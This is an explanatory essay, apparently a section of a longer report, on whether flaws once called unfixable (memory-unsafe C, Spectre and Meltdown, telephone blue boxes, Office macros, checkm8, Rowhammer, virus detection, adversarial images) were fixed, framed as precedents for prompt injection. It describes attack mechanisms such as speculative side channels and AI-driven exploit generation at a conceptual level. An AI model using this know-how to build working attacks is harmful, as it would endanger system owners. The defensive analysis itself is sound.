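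Rust, whose first stable version appeared in 2015, was designed to avoid that trade-off. Its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that could use memory after it has been released. It adds length checks where it can't tell in advance that an access is safe. Programmers can mark code "unsafe" to work with hardware or C code, and the compiler then permits some operations it can't verify. Even safe code depends on the hardware working correctly, and Rowhammer attacks can corrupt data in memory chips by accessing them repeatedly.

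Before Android changed languages, most of the serious security flaws in large C and C++ products were memory flaws. 8kSec's *Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) on iOS Deep Dive* reports that Microsoft and Google each attributed about 70% of the severe vulnerabilities in their code to memory flaws. ThreatDown gives the same share for serious security bugs in Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. These figures are several years old and cover only severe flaws in particular companies' code, so they don't mean that memory flaws cause 70% of all vulnerabilities or attacks today.

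Android began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019, when memory flaws made up 76% of its vulnerabilities. Five years later, the share was 24% (Google, 2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it fell below 20% in 2025, counting vulnerabilities in both Google's and outside developers' code for the Android platform.

The number of memory flaws in Android fell along with their share, so the share didn't fall only because other flaws became more common. ThreatDown gives 223 memory flaws in 2019 and 85 in 2022. Google projected 36 for 2024 from the 27 it had recorded by September, and The Hacker News (2025) later gave the year's figure as fewer than 50. If the counts and shares cover the same records, Android's vulnerabilities of all kinds fell from about 290 in 2019 to 150 in 2024, while those unrelated to memory rose from about 70 to 114.

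### Why old code could stay

Android achieved this while most of its code was still in unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that flaws in existing code have a limited life. People gradually find and repair them, and code that nobody changes doesn't acquire new ones. If the average flaw lasts $\lambda$ years, and flaws disappear at a constant rate, then the density of flaws after $t$ years is

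$$d(t) = d(0)\,e^{-t/\lambda}.$$

With the average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years that Google uses for its own projects, five-year-old code has $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of the flaws it began with, 7.4 times fewer than new code. A 2022 study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, giving a factor of 3.4. With either figure, a large share of the flaws at any time are in code that developers recently wrote or changed, and new code in a safe language adds almost none.

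Google simulated a system that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to move its new code to safe languages. The number of memory flaws fell steeply even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Google's conclusion that rewriting becomes less worthwhile as code ages. This largely answers the objection of 2013, since most of the benefit didn't depend on rewriting the billions of lines of C that were too expensive to replace.

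The evidence is good, but it comes from one company, which chose the policy and measured the result, and there was no version of Android without Rust for comparison. Google was also making its remaining C and C++ code safer over the same years, and it says this may be why the decline was larger than the simulation predicted.

Vander Stoep offers a more direct comparison. Android's engineers have found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. A rate based on a single flaw is uncertain, but even the top of the usual 95% range for one observed event would be only about 1.1 per million lines, roughly 900 times lower than the C and C++ rate. The true gap may be smaller because people have had more years to find flaws in the older code, but that bias would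 have to be enormous to explain the whole gap.

The single Rust flaw was a buffer overflow in an image library, and engineers caught it before any public release. It would not have been exploitable anyway on phones using Android's standard memory allocator, which puts inaccessible memory around large blocks. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe passages, so this older mitigation is still useful alongside Rust, the complete fix.

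The cost argument against switching to Rust has also partly reversed. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that engineers withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. The figures compare Google staff working on the same platform, but their tasks may have differed in difficulty. A small firm whose programmers know only C would face training costs that Google could easily absorb.

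Outside Android, adoption of memory-safe languages is much less complete. The FBI and CISA found in 2024 that more than half of critical open-source projects use memory-unsafe languages, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Pant and colleagues, who compare overflows with prompt injection, say that mature defences arrived about three decades after overflows were discovered, and that safe languages are still replacing unsafe code.

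### AI systems that find flaws in bulk

In 2026 security flaws became much easier to find. Mozilla's Firefox browser received 20 to 30 security fixes a month throughout 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity. Mozilla's published sample includes many use-after-free errors and other memory errors, but also other kinds of mistakes, so not all of the flaws were memory flaws.

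OpenAI ran a larger search of the Linux kernel in October 2026. Markovic's (2026) *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* reports that AI agents narrowed the search to about 7% of the code and found 2,308 possible bugs, 1,724 of which other agents reproduced. The system built working attacks for 948 distinct flaws, each of which would let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* says the system also produced patches for all 948, and puts the cost at $1.2 million. Linux is mostly written in C, so memory flaws probably account for many of the 948, but OpenAI's headline figures don't count them separately.

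These results complicate Google's account of ageing code. Anthropic says that many of the flaws Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old, and one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27. If flaws last 2.5 years on average, only about 2% should last ten years and about one in 3,000 should last twenty. Anthropic searched different software, and a few very old flaws among thousands would not be surprising. But the earlier averages included only flaws that somebody had found, which probably made old code seem to have fewer flaws than it did.

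The argument for writing new code in a safe language still holds, because Rust keeps new flaws out however slowly the old ones disappear. But we should be somewhat less confident about leaving old C code alone. AI search now offers a way to clean up that code without rewriting it. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports Mozilla's argument that "the defects are finite" and that it is becoming possible to track down every one.

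Any single version of Firefox has a finite number of defects, but its developers change the program constantly, and new C++ code brings new flaws. A search that found nothing would not prove that no flaws were left, since a stronger model might find more. Mozilla says it has not yet found all the existing ones. Bulk discovery is a much better form of patching and could greatly reduce the number of memory flaws, but it would not make them impossible.

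People also have to check and install the repairs. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic's search of 281 open-source projects had produced 23,019 candidate flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 1,726 (91%), so most of the rest may well be real. Only 97 fixes had reached the projects' code. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has warned of a dangerous transition in which AI finds flaws faster than organisations can repair them. Repair has sped up since then, at least for Linux, where TechSpot (2026) puts the number of recorded vulnerabilities fixed per kernel release at nearly 2,000, up from about 500.

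Attackers can run the same kind of search, which matters most for defences that only make attacks more difficult. OpenAI's agents succeeded on Linux machines with the standard protections switched on, at an average computing cost of $1,279 per distinct flaw. That figure excludes the cost of the staff who built the agent system, and an attacker would first need access to an account on the machine. Even so, canaries and address randomisation were useful largely because scarce experts needed a long time to get past them, and that work is becoming cheap.

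Some design changes held up better. Mozilla had earlier changed Firefox to block one route out of its sandbox, instead of fixing each flaw that used the route. When its engineers read the logs of the AI search, they found many attempts to escape that way, all of which had failed.

Android's latest published share dates from November 2025, before most of this searching began. If AI tools find long-standing flaws in its older C and C++ code, the number of recorded flaws could rise in 2026 even as the code becomes safer.

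## Were speculative-execution flaws in processors fixed?

Chip designers have fixed Meltdown but not Spectre. Researchers disclosed the two flaws together in January 2018. Both let a program read memory that belongs to other programs or to the operating system, even when the software has no bugs. Intel was selling processors without Meltdown within about a year. Researchers were still publishing flaws related to both in November 2026.

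### How a discarded guess leaves a trace

Fetching a value from a computer's main memory can take more than a hundred times as long as adding two numbers. Processors therefore keep recently used values in a cache, a small and much faster memory on the chip. They also save time through speculative execution. When a program reaches a decision that depends on a value still on its way from memory, the processor guesses the outcome from the outcomes of earlier decisions and carries on instead of waiting. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results and goes back to the decision.

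*Spectre Attacks* (2018) recounts that people assumed wrong guesses had no security implications, because the program never receives the discarded results. But a value that the processor fetched after a wrong guess stays in the cache, and a program can detect this with a clock, because cached values arrive sooner. Engineers call such an unintended source of information a side channel.

Suppose a clerk at an archive starts work on every request while a colleague checks the reader's pass. A reader without a pass asks the clerk to open a sealed file, look at its first letter and bring the encyclopaedia volume for that letter. The clerk fetches the volume, the colleague reports that there is no pass, and the reader gets nothing. The reader then asks for the volumes one at a time. Volume M arrives at once because it is already behind the desk, so the reader learns that the file begins with M.

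### Why Meltdown was easier to remove

Meltdown let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory, which a processor should prevent. Most Intel chips of the time, and a few others, blocked such reads too late. By the time the chip rejected the request, it had already used the forbidden value in later steps that left a trace in the cache. Haas, one of Meltdown's discoverers, compares the processor to a factory that inspects its products only as they leave, which keeps faulty products from getting out but doesn't stop an attack on the production line.

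Spectre works even if the processor checks permissions on time, because the attacker makes the processor guess wrongly while it runs a program that is entitled to read the secret. In the archive, this would be like a clerk who serves a reader with a valid pass but guesses wrongly what that reader wants.

Even in a memory-safe language, the processor may predict that a bounds check will succeed and read past the end of the buffer before the check finishes. Speculative steps never change the program's data, so the attacker can only read memory, not take over the program as in an ordinary overflow. In a second variant, the processor predicts the wrong destination for a jump.

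Designers could remove Meltdown by checking memory permissions earlier, without slowing prediction. To remove Spectre, which no single check would fix, they would have to either stop the processor from predicting, which would make it much slower, or ensure that a wrong prediction leaves no trace an attacker can measure.

McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019), in *Spectre is here to stay*, explain why traces are so hard to avoid. They worked at Google on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript programs in web pages. Their model distinguishes what a program can see of the machine from the chip's full internal state, $\mu$, which includes the cache and the history behind each prediction. A function $R$ gives the visible state for each internal state. In simplified form, a timing channel exists when two internal states look the same to the program but run at different speeds:

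$$R(\mu_0) = R(\mu_1), \qquad t(\mu_0) \neq t(\mu_1),$$

where $t$ is the time the next steps take. A program that can put the chip into either state has stored one bit, and anyone with a clock can read it. Caches and predictors speed up programs by creating exactly such differences, so the leak comes from optimisation in general and not from an error in one chip.

### What people predicted in 2018 and 2019

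The first official advice, a note from CERT/CC, said, "Fully removing the vulnerability requires replacing vulnerable CPU hardware," as quoted in Softpedia's *Security org provides awkward advice in CPU bug saga* (2018). By 5 January, CERT/CC had removed that sentence and recommended only software updates. In a statement carried by VentureBeat (2018), it said that it was "not currently recommending hardware replacement" and explained that the flaws arose from a complex interaction between processors and operating systems.

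CERT/CC could withdraw the original sentence without having been wrong about the cause, because that sentence described what removing the cause would take and the revised advice covered what owners should do that week. Few owners could have followed the original sentence anyway, since, as Business Insider's *The US Government brutally laid out the magnitude* pointed out, there were hardly any powerful processors without speculative execution to buy.

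Others were just as pessimistic. *Spectre and Meltdown Attacks against Microprocessors* (2018), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, said the only real solution was to throw the computers away and buy new ones, but added that this was no solution. The web address of an Ars Technica story included the words "every modern processor has unfixable security flaws". The US government was more measured. CISA's *Meltdown and Spectre Side-Channel Vulnerability Guidance* said Spectre lay in the architecture and was "not easily patched", but was also harder to exploit.

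Spectre's discoverers chose the name partly because they expected the flaw to last. Their website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, says the flaw is hard to fix and so "will haunt us for quite some time".

A year later, McIlroy and colleagues made the more precise claim that, on the hardware of the time, no known software defence could fully keep secrets from hostile code running in the same process (a running program with its own area of memory). They had found that such code could usually build what they called a universal read gadget, a routine that reads any address in the process, even in languages designed to prevent such reads.

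They reached this view after trying the alternatives. Browser makers had reduced the precision of the clocks available to web pages, but the V8 team showed that a program can repeat a tiny timing difference until a coarse clock registers it. Another defence, masking, adds arithmetic that sets an address to zero whenever the processor has guessed wrongly. The team proved that a thorough version of masking stops the bounds-check variant in their model of a processor. But an engineer working on V8 later added an optimisation that accidentally removed some of the protections.

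Companies announced variant 4 on 21 May 2018, less than five months after the original flaws (WeLiveSecurity, 2018). In this variant, the processor wrongly guesses that a read doesn't depend on an earlier write. McIlroy and colleagues wrote that variant 4 "defeats everything we could think of". They called protection in future hardware "a completely open design problem", but did not say that better processors were impossible.

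### Patches, new chips and a different boundary

Operating systems contained Meltdown on existing machines through kernel page-table isolation. Previously, the kernel's memory was part of every program's memory map, protected only by a permission check that the processor enforced too late. A patched system removes nearly all of that memory from the map while an ordinary program runs, which leaves Meltdown almost nothing to read. The patch slows programs down because the system must switch maps whenever they call the kernel.

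Google engineers devised the retpoline to defend against the jump variant of Spectre. It replaces the vulnerable kind of jump with code that makes the processor guess a harmless destination. McIlroy and colleagues noted that the retpoline relied on the processor's separate predictor for return addresses and on a peculiarity of Intel's chips.

Chip makers also issued new microcode, the updatable low-level instructions inside a processor, so that operating systems could erase or restrict predictions. Intel's first updates caused machines to reboot, and on 22 January 2018 the company told customers to stop installing them, according to the University of Michigan's *Apply updates for computer chip vulnerabilities* (2018).

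New processors then removed Meltdown itself. Intel's later designs enforce the kernel rule in time, and *CCX* (2026) notes that Arm makes the equivalent protection mandatory on its confidential computing platform. Newer chips also have built-in Spectre defences that keep the kernel from using predictions an ordinary program has planted. These defences have been less dependable, and *CCX* warns that most modern hardware countermeasures against such side channels "have proven insufficient over time".

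Browsers were the hardest case because they constantly run code from strangers. When sites in two tabs shared a process, a script from one could read the other's data. After its software defences proved incomplete, Chrome switched to **site isolation**, which puts each site in a separate process. A script can still use Spectre to read everything in its own process, but that process should no longer contain another site's passwords or messages. The feature was not invented for Spectre. Chrome 63 had offered it as an option that used more memory in December 2017, according to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Spectre and Meltdown Attacks* (2018).

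Site isolation is containment. It leaves the leak in place and relies on process boundaries, instead of the programming language, to keep data separate. It works only as long as the processor and operating system keep processes apart, and later attacks have tested that separation too. Firefox had not finished deploying site isolation as of September 2026, according to *Branch Target Reuse* (2026), a project page from VUSec, a security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam.

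### What the defences cost

Early estimates of how much the patches slowed computers varied widely. UCI relayed a projection that patched Intel servers could lose 17% to 23% of their performance. ePanorama's *‘Kernel memory leaking’ Intel processor design flaw* (2018) relays that Linux 4.15 with page-table isolation ran only 1–2% slower than version 4.11. Some of the other changes between those versions made Linux faster, so the isolation itself may have slowed it by more than that.

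The V8 team measured its defences separately on Octane, a set of JavaScript tests.

| Defence in V8 | Effect on running time |
|---|---|
| Stop speculation at every branch | 2.8 times as long |
| Retpolines for every indirect jump | 1.52 times as long |
| Masking after all safety checks | 19% longer |
| Masking array positions only | 10% longer |

Stopping speculation slowed programs far more than any other defence in the table, and it still didn't protect against variant 4. Protecting against variant 4 would have needed a barrier before every read from memory, which McIlroy and colleagues expected to slow programs by orders of magnitude.

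The slowdown depends as much on the type of work as on the defence. A program that constantly calls the kernel is delayed at each call, while one that spends an hour on arithmetic is barely affected. Jonathan Behrens, Adam Belay and Frans Kaashoek compared several generations of Intel and AMD processors in 2022. For work that relies heavily on the operating system, the total slowdown from the defences had fallen by as much as ten times, to about 3% on the newest chips, because new hardware made the slowest patches unnecessary. A JavaScript test still ran about 20% slower, with little improvement between generations. Single-process calculation and virtual machines showed no significant slowdown on any of the chips.

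This pattern fits the difference between the flaws. The overhead on kernel work fell largely because chip designers had removed Meltdown. JavaScript still needed protection from hostile code in the same process because the cause of Spectre remained.

Patches for new variants can slow processors again, even when their owners expected no further slowdown. The 2022 paper that introduced the Retbleed attack measured overheads of 14% for the AMD patch and 39% for the Intel patch. In 2023, Intel warned that its fix for another attack, Downfall, could slow some workloads by up to 50%. Those workloads depend heavily on one group of instructions that most software uses much less.

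### New variants every year

Researchers have found far more variants than anyone needs to remember. These are some of the main ones.

| Year | Flaw | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Meltdown, Spectre, variants 3A and 4 | Most fast processors, in differing combinations |
| 2019 | ZombieLoad and related leaks | Data passing through buffers inside Intel chips |
| 2022 | Retbleed | Intel and AMD systems, including some with retpolines |
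| 2023 | Downfall | Intel chips, through instructions that collect scattered values |
| 2023 | Inception | AMD chips, through return predictions |
| 2023 | iLeakage | Browsers on Apple devices |
| 2024 | TikTag | Arm's memory tagging, including on Pixel phones |
| 2025 | SLAP | Apple chips, through guesses about memory addresses |
| 2025 | Chimera | The boundary between programs and the kernel |
| 2025 | Transient Scheduler Attacks | AMD chips |
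| 2025 | VMScape | Virtual machines that share a server |
| 2026 | TONTOU | Intel and AMD defences that clear or isolate predictions |
| 2026 | Branch Target Reuse | Software that generates code as it runs |
| 2026 | SKYFALL | Protected virtual machines on AMD chips |

The list includes several different flaws, not one that survived a dozen repairs. ZombieLoad, Downfall and SKYFALL are closer to Meltdown, since they expose data that a particular chip design mishandles, and a manufacturer can correct them one by one. Some others came from mistakes in a defence. *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (Wikner, 2024) describes an Intel command that should have erased all predictions of a certain kind but kept some because of faulty microcode.

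Retbleed, Inception, TONTOU and Branch Target Reuse are better evidence that Spectre is hard to remove, because each exploits prediction despite defences built to prevent this. Retbleed used return instructions, which retpolines depend on. After Inception, AMD systems received a new defence called Safe RET, which TONTOU bypassed three years later.

TONTOU, which two MIT researchers published in August 2026, exploits the short interval between clearing the processor's predictions and using them. On AMD systems the interval is just two instructions long. Gordon (2026), in *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*, reports that the researchers tested four generations of Intel and AMD processors and caused wrong predictions on both makes. Intel's built-in protection held on one generation and failed on another. On an AMD machine with a current Linux kernel, the attack read protected memory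 at about five bytes per second and copied the file containing the system's password hash in half of the attempts. (A hash is a scrambled form of the password.)

Clearing the predictions a second time looks workable on AMD chips, but on Intel chips it might make the attack more reliable. Newer Intel chips have an instruction that seems to help. AMD issued a fix and Intel paid the researchers a bounty, according to *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (Bada, 2026).

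Branch Target Reuse followed in September. VUSec built an attack that read arbitrary memory through the Linux kernel on modern Intel chips, at eight bytes per second, despite all enabled defences. The hardware vendors replied that software makers should stop it with defences the chips already offered, and Linux and Oracle did so. Users can thus remain exposed even when a processor has an adequate defence in principle, because somebody still has to work out where to apply it and accept the delay.

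Even manufacturers have trouble telling which of their chips leak data. AMD had said that its Zen 5 processors were not vulnerable to the Transient Scheduler Attacks of 2025. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that AMD reversed its position in November 2026 and disclosed another flaw of the same type. Google had already blocked attacks between its cloud customers' virtual machines, but customers needed an operating system patch to protect programs within each machine. On 12 November, Debian's main releases still lacked the fix for the new flaw.

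The newest of these attacks, *SKYFALL*, was published online by mid-November 2026. It lets privileged software, such as the system running a cloud server, recover virtual-machine data that AMD's hardware should keep secret even from the server's operator. It builds on the Transient Scheduler Attacks and exploits gaps in the defences against them. Most computer owners don't face this threat, because anyone with such privileges on an ordinary machine can already read its memory.

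New processor families start with the same problem. In August 2026, SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* reported that researchers had demonstrated all the major Spectre variants on commercial chips based on RISC-V, an open processor design. Defences written for Intel and Arm chips did not transfer directly. McIlroy and colleagues had warned in 2019 that any processor that uses speculative execution might leak data.

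Research may still produce a more thorough repair. *SCHERI* (2026) presents provably secure speculation for CHERI, the capability design that also prevents buffer overflows. Its guarantee concerns the constant-time policy, a set of rules, used mostly in cryptography, for writing programs whose timing and memory use reveal no secrets. Most programs don't follow those rules, and CHERI chips are still rare.

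### Almost no known attacks

Nobody seems to have publicly documented a criminal or spy stealing data through one of these flaws. CERT NZ's *Meltdown and Spectre CPU vulnerabilities* (January 2018) reported no known active exploitation, although working demonstrations were already public. The Hacker News found none of the three AMD flaws of November 2026 in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and neither AMD nor Google reported any attacks. The closest to an exception was a working Spectre exploit that the researcher Julien Voisin found in 2021 on VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files. It appeared to come from a commercial toolkit for security testers and had no known victims.

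Part of the explanation is probably that attackers have easier options. Spectre requires running code on the victim's machine, and an attacker who can already do that can often find an ordinary software flaw that gives full control. Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape* criticizes some laboratory attacks on cloud servers for assuming that malicious software is already on the host, when the damage has been done. VMScape drew attention because it worked from a customer's virtual machine, without malicious software on the host.

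Low speed is another obstacle. At five bytes per second, copying a gigabyte would take more than six years. But a short secret, such as a password or an encryption key, is a realistic target, and the attacker in the TONTOU demonstration needed only a short secret.

The lack of known attacks is decent evidence that criminals have not used Spectre on a large scale, because a campaign with thousands of victims would probably have left tools, stolen data or boasts for somebody to find. It is much weaker evidence that spies have not used Spectre carefully against a few targets. Speculative attacks only read memory, so they leave no altered files. A stolen key gives no sign of how the thief got it, so an investigator might never consider the processor.

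This record also can't show how dangerous the flaws would have been without any defences, because manufacturers began issuing patches almost immediately. Since the defences were mostly on during this period, the record can't be used to argue that turning them off to regain speed would be safe.

### How the predictions turned out

CERT/CC's original sentence, taken literally, was right about Meltdown. Patches kept attackers from reading the kernel's memory on old chips, but only new chips removed the cause. For Spectre, the sentence wrongly implied that replacing the hardware would work. Anyone who replaced a computer in 2018 has still had to install Spectre patches ever since. For both flaws, the revised advice to update the software was better to follow.

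The forecast of "quite some time" was safe because it gave no date, but it has come true by any ordinary reading. *SpecIBT* (2026) notes that Spectre attacks still sometimes succeed against the Linux kernel after many developers spent years on its defences, often because of mistakes in the code, poor trade-offs between security and speed, and optimistic assumptions. Better tools could reduce these human failings, so eight years of broken defences don't prove that every future defence must break.

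The claim by McIlroy and colleagues has held up best, partly because it was so specific. It covered software defences, on existing hardware, against hostile code in the same process. A general-purpose software defence that needed no hardware help would have refuted it, and none has appeared. The claim had a small test in 2026 involving Oracle's GraalVM, a system for running programs in several languages, which still relied on masking to confine untrusted code in its strictest mode. VUSec found a way for speculation to skip the mask, although activity inside GraalVM happened to disrupt the attack in VUSec's experiments. Oracle then added a defence.

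The predictions were less accurate about harm. Schneier wrote in his post that the security of nearly every computer had become "a lot worse", which was a reasonable view of the technical facts. But the public record since then shows expensive patches and slower programs, with hardly any victims.

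## What happened to other flaws that were called unfixable?

SQL injection, buffer overflows and Spectre are unusually famous, so they make a poor sample on their own. Other flaws with a similar reputation had different outcomes. Telephone companies removed one by rebuilding their network, and phone owners got rid of another by buying new phones. Image classifiers still have a third, which researchers have been working on since 2013.

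### Control tones on telephone lines

From the 1950s, American telephone exchanges set up long-distance calls with audible tones sent on the same line as the callers' voices. The equipment couldn't distinguish the exchanges' tones from a caller's, so anyone who played the right tones into a telephone could control the switches and make free calls. By the 1960s, people were building small devices called blue boxes to do this.

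*Secrets of the Little Blue Box* (Rosenbaum, 1971), published in *Esquire*, quotes a maker of blue boxes, identified by the false name Al Gilbertson. He said the phone company could stop careful users only by changing its whole long-distance technology, "which will take them a few billion dollars and twenty years". This was a claim about cost, and the company's own engineers broadly agreed. *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (Ritchie and Menard, 1978) described the tones as "susceptible to fraud" and explained that years of study had found no workable replacement, because the tones suited the electromechanical switches of the time and the company had invested so much in them.

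The remedy was to send the control signals over a separate channel that customers couldn't reach. A companion article to Ritchie and Menard's describes an earlier, mechanical version that ran between New York and Philadelphia from the 1920s to the 1940s but was expensive to maintain. Computer-controlled exchanges made the idea practical, and the first link of the new system opened in May 1976 between Madison, Wisconsin, and Chicago. The company planned to cover about 80% of the lines between long-distance exchanges by 1985.

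Blue-box fraud was one reason for the change, but the company would have had good reasons to pay for it anyway. With tones, a call that crossed several links could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect, and every voice line needed its own signalling equipment at both ends. The new system was faster and made new services possible.

AT&T's internal manual *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling Intertoll Signaling Links* (1978) stated that the separate channel had reduced blue-box fraud but could not eliminate it until the entire network used the channel. Blue boxes had stopped working in nearly all of the United States by the late 1980s, so Gilbertson's estimate of twenty years was good. Gilbertson's claim that the company could do nothing in the meantime was too strong. Rosenbaum's article itself mentions a series of arrests, some of which began with irregular billing records.

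The separate channel keeps callers' sounds from reaching the controls, but it does not verify that a control message comes from an honest telephone company. Its successor, Signalling System 7 (SS7), dates from around 1980, when a few companies ran the networks and trusted each other. Thousands of organisations can now get access to it. According to EPIC, an American privacy group, people have known for more than a decade that outsiders can use SS7 to locate a phone, intercept its text messages, eavesdrop on calls or disrupt service.

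Operators mitigate SS7's flaws by filtering suspicious messages. Replacing SS7 is slow because networks everywhere have to remain compatible. EPIC (2024) noted that SS7 still served most of the world's conventional telephone calls, and that phones on upgraded networks may fall back to it. Diameter, the protocol that took over much of SS7's work in 4G networks, also has serious weaknesses.

In November 2026 EPIC obtained and published a report on SS7 that CISA had commissioned in 2022 and kept from the public. EPIC says the report shows that attackers have exploited SS7's weaknesses and still do. Claims Journal's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026) says the report called the situation "perilous". The Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Warner Demand Release of CISA Report* blames federal inaction on telephone security for repeated foreign spying, and cites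 Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone companies. That operation broke into the companies' own equipment, so it is not good evidence about SS7 in particular.

### Macros in Office documents

A macro is a small program stored inside a document, for example to update the totals in a spreadsheet. In 1995 a virus called Concept spread through macros in Microsoft Word documents. It did little damage, and Microsoft called it a "prank macro". The Melissa virus of March 1999 was more disruptive, because it mailed itself to the first fifty people in each victim's address book.

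Word was running macros as designed, so Microsoft had no faulty code to repair. No prominent specialist seems to have called the problem unfixable, but blocking macros would have disrupted the many customers who relied on them for everyday office work. Microsoft therefore left the decision to the user. Office 97 displayed a warning, and later versions had a button for enabling macros. Criminals then included instructions in their documents to press the button.

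In February 2022 Microsoft announced that five Office programs would block macros in files from the internet, with no button to override the block. Windows marks downloaded files, and Office blocks macros in files with that mark. The rule depends on where the file came from, so Office doesn't have to determine whether a macro is malicious. Microsoft started the change in April, suspended it in July after customers complained, and resumed it about two weeks later.

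The security company Proofpoint counted about two-thirds fewer macro attachments in malicious email campaigns in June 2022 than in October 2021. Most users didn't have the block yet, so many criminals had apparently switched methods in anticipation. They turned to other file types, including disk images, whose contents didn't get the mark until Microsoft changed this in November 2022. Organisations can still allow the macros they need, so this flaw is contained.

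### Boot code that nobody can change

In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the iPhone's read-only boot code, and called it permanent and unpatchable. The code had a use-after-free error in every iPhone from the 4S to the X. The claim was about phones already sold, and it was correct.

The danger was limited from the start. An attacker had to connect a cable to the phone, and restarting the phone removed the effects. On the newer affected models, the attack did not by itself decrypt data protected by the owner's passcode. Apple was also already selling phones with the A12 chip, which didn't have the flaw. Apple's main operating system releases of 2025 don't run on any affected iPhone or iPad, so most of these devices are probably no longer in use.

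Most people escaped checkm8 by replacing their devices, but some newer devices have the same kind of flaw. The usbliter8 attack of June 2026, which Paganini described, works on the A12 and A13 chips, so anyone who replaced a vulnerable phone with an iPhone 11 has a phone with a different unpatchable flaw. Nintendo, by contrast, corrected the Switch's boot code in consoles made from about mid-2018, within months of the flaw's disclosure, but it had already sold nearly 18 million consoles by the end of March 2018.

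### Rowhammer

Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that if a program reads one row often enough between refreshes, bits in neighbouring rows can change. They found such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The following year, Google researchers used the effect to let an ordinary program take full control of a computer.

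Manufacturers then built a protection called Target Row Refresh into DDR4, the next generation of memory, and some prematurely advertised their products as free of Rowhammer. The protection detects rows that a program reads unusually often and refreshes their neighbours sooner. But a chip can track only a few rows at a time, and researchers found access patterns that evaded detection. In 2020 a team including VUSec caused errors in 13 of 42 DDR4 modules. In 2021 a team led from ETH Zurich used better patterns to cause errors in all 40 modules it tested. Error-correcting memory, which servers use, had also proved only a partial defence.

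DDR5 memory initially kept the same general approach. In September 2025, researchers from ETH Zurich and Google published Phoenix, an attack that caused errors in all 15 DDR5 modules they tested, all made by SK Hynix. They pointed out that nobody can update memory chips already in use, so these will stay vulnerable for years. Refreshing the memory three times as often stopped the attack but slowed a standard set of programs by 8.4%.

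A more thorough defence entered the DDR5 standard in April 2024. The chip counts the reads of each row separately, so an attacker can't overwhelm the tracker by using many rows. When a count becomes too high, the chip makes the processor pause while it refreshes the neighbouring rows. The limit still has to be low enough for the particular chip, and this is getting harder. The smallest number of reads that caused an error fell from 139,000 in the 2014 study to under 10,000 by 2020, as manufacturers packed cells more tightly.

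The counters also slow memory down, by up to about 10% in some researchers' simulations. In 2025 researchers showed that a program could learn something about other programs' activity by timing the pauses, the same kind of side channel that Spectre relies on. Phoenix isn't evidence against the counters, because the modules it defeated didn't have them. The counters may completely fix the problem in new memory, but they haven't been exposed to attack for long. As with Spectre, nobody seems to have publicly documented a criminal attack that used Rowhammer.

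### A proof about computer viruses

Few early claims of impossibility came with a proof, but in 1984 Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program is a virus.

Suppose a perfect virus detector exists. Someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector classifies it as "not a virus". If the detector does so, the program spreads, so it is a virus and the detector was wrong. If the detector flags it as a virus, the program never spreads, so the detector was wrong again. A perfect detector therefore can't exist, no matter how much computing power is available.

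This is an impossibility in principle, the strongest of the four senses of "unfixable", and it has stood for more than forty years. It rules out only a detector that never misses a virus and never flags a clean program. In 2000 David Chess and Steve White of IBM extended it to a looser definition of detection. Neither result rules out a scanner that catches 99% of the viruses actually in circulation.

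Companies began selling antivirus programs a few years after Cohen's result. Their early products looked for pieces of code from known viruses, so they missed new ones. Later products also monitored what programs did, and their makers accepted that they would sometimes miss a virus or block a harmless program. Criminals could buy the same products and adjust their software until it was no longer detected. Detection has been useful, but it always leaves some risk.

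Cohen also described the alternative of restricting the sharing of programs and information so that a virus could not spread, but considered it too limiting for most users. Decades later, phone makers adopted a moderate version. An iPhone normally runs only programs that Apple has approved, and confines each one to its own area. A malicious program that passes Apple's review can still do harm, but usually much less than a virus could on a 1990s computer.

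### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

An image classifier assigns a picture to a category, such as "cat" or "lorry". Most are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples rather than written rules. In December 2013 Christian Szegedy of Google and six colleagues reported that they could make a network misclassify a picture by making changes too small for people to see. Other networks often misclassified the same altered pictures, which are called adversarial examples. In a demonstration a year later, a network classified a photograph as a panda with 58% confidence and then, after an invisible change, as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

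Adversarial images are the closest precedent for prompt injection within machine learning. In both cases, the attacker supplies ordinary input to a system whose behaviour comes from training, and engineers can't point to a faulty line of code to correct. An adversarial image contains no commands, though, so the system isn't confusing instructions with data.

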